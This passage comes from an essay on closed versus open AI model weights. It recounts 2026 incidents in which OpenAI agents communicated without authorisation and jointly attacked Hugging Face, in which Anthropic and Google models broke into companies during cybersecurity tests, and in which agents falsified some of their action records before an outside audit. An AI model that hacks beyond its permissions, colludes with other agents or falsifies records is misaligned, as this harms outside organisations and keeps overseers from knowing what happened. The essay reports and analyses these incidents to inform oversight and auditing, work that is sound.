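When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the alarm to the attack the next day. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July. Its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), dates the first sign of unauthorised communication between its AI agents to 12 May. A team had noticed such activity by late May, but those leading the response to a related incident in July did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

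Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into a total of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the two organisations the company managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions online during AISI's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

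According to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*, Meta said its case involved neither an escape from a secure environment nor a sophisticated attack. Google's model had entered three companies' systems because Google's testing partner made a mistake, Moon (2026) explains in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. The partner, Irregular, had told all the affected AI companies by late July. Google made sure the three companies knew, but it did not tell the public. It said public disclosure was unnecessary because its safety checks had worked and Gemini had stopped itself in each case, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). By then, Google was one of the few large AI developers that had not disclosed a security lapse, Sabin (2026) noted in *Google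 is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

These incidents show that a company can keep a model's weights secret and still lose control of the model, but not that closed models are as dangerous as open ones in the hands of the public. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off some of the usual safeguards for their tests, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. Anyone can permanently run an open model without such safeguards. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon be as capable.

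The incidents also made an expert assessment out of date. In October 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described people working with AI as the main near-term hacking threat, because AI systems still had significant difficulty carrying out whole attacks alone. Nine months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them to.

Outsiders could check very little on their own. Hugging Face could detect the attack but needed OpenAI to identify the model. Two of Anthropic's victims found out only when the company contacted them. The public might never have heard about Google's case without a newspaper report. The open-weights letter is therefore right that closed models can fail in ways outsiders don't see.

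### Withdrawing a model after an incident

Defenders of closed models can reply that OpenAI was able to withdraw the model that did most of the damage. It deactivated and encrypted the model, which it had never planned to release, and restricted researchers' access. Krikorian's objection that an off switch works only on a company's customers does not apply, because nobody else had a copy. If OpenAI had published the weights in June, before it understood the problem, it could have warned people but not removed the model from their computers.

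An owner can't withdraw a model until it discovers the problem. OpenAI's alarm on 19 July came 68 days after the first warning sign and more than a week after the agents began attacking Hugging Face. Outsiders also have to trust the owner to keep the model switched off. Independent researchers might have noticed the dangerous behaviour earlier if they had been able to test the model, but OpenAI could have given them access without publishing the weights.

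### Auditors inside the company

OpenAI later let outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at its offices for a total of six days, without pay from OpenAI. The company gave them more than 1,000 unredacted records of its agents' actions and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the records the investigators evaluated, so future auditors will need to check that the records are accurate.

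If the weights had been public, outsiders could have tested how the models involved behaved, but they could not have seen what the 1,200 agents did in July. The table separates checks that need published weights from those an auditor could do inside the company.

| Task | What it requires | Does it need public weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct an incident | The owner's records and staff | No |
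| Trace bad behaviour to its cause in training | Training records and earlier versions of the model | No |
| Search a model for hidden loyalties | The weights and, ideally, the training data | No, though more people could search |
| Let any researcher repeat an experiment on a model's internal signals | A copy that the owner cannot change or withdraw | Yes |
| Analyse an attack without sharing private data | A model on the victim's own computers | No, but the alternative is a private licence |

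Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders test it, including competitors and hostile critics whom no owner would have chosen. They may look for problems that an invited auditor would miss. An auditor inside the company can see far more, but the company may decide what the auditor examines. Casper and colleagues argue that research on open models needs published methods and evaluations as well as weights. Much of that information would also help people check closed models.

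The OpenAI investigation was limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company asked the investigators to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. They did not assess the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, although they said they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they couldn't vouch for it.

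METR wants future investigations to also establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that such work could take weeks or months and would require deep access. Investigators would also need the right to choose which events to examine, which would have allowed those at OpenAI to start with the warning sign on 12 May.
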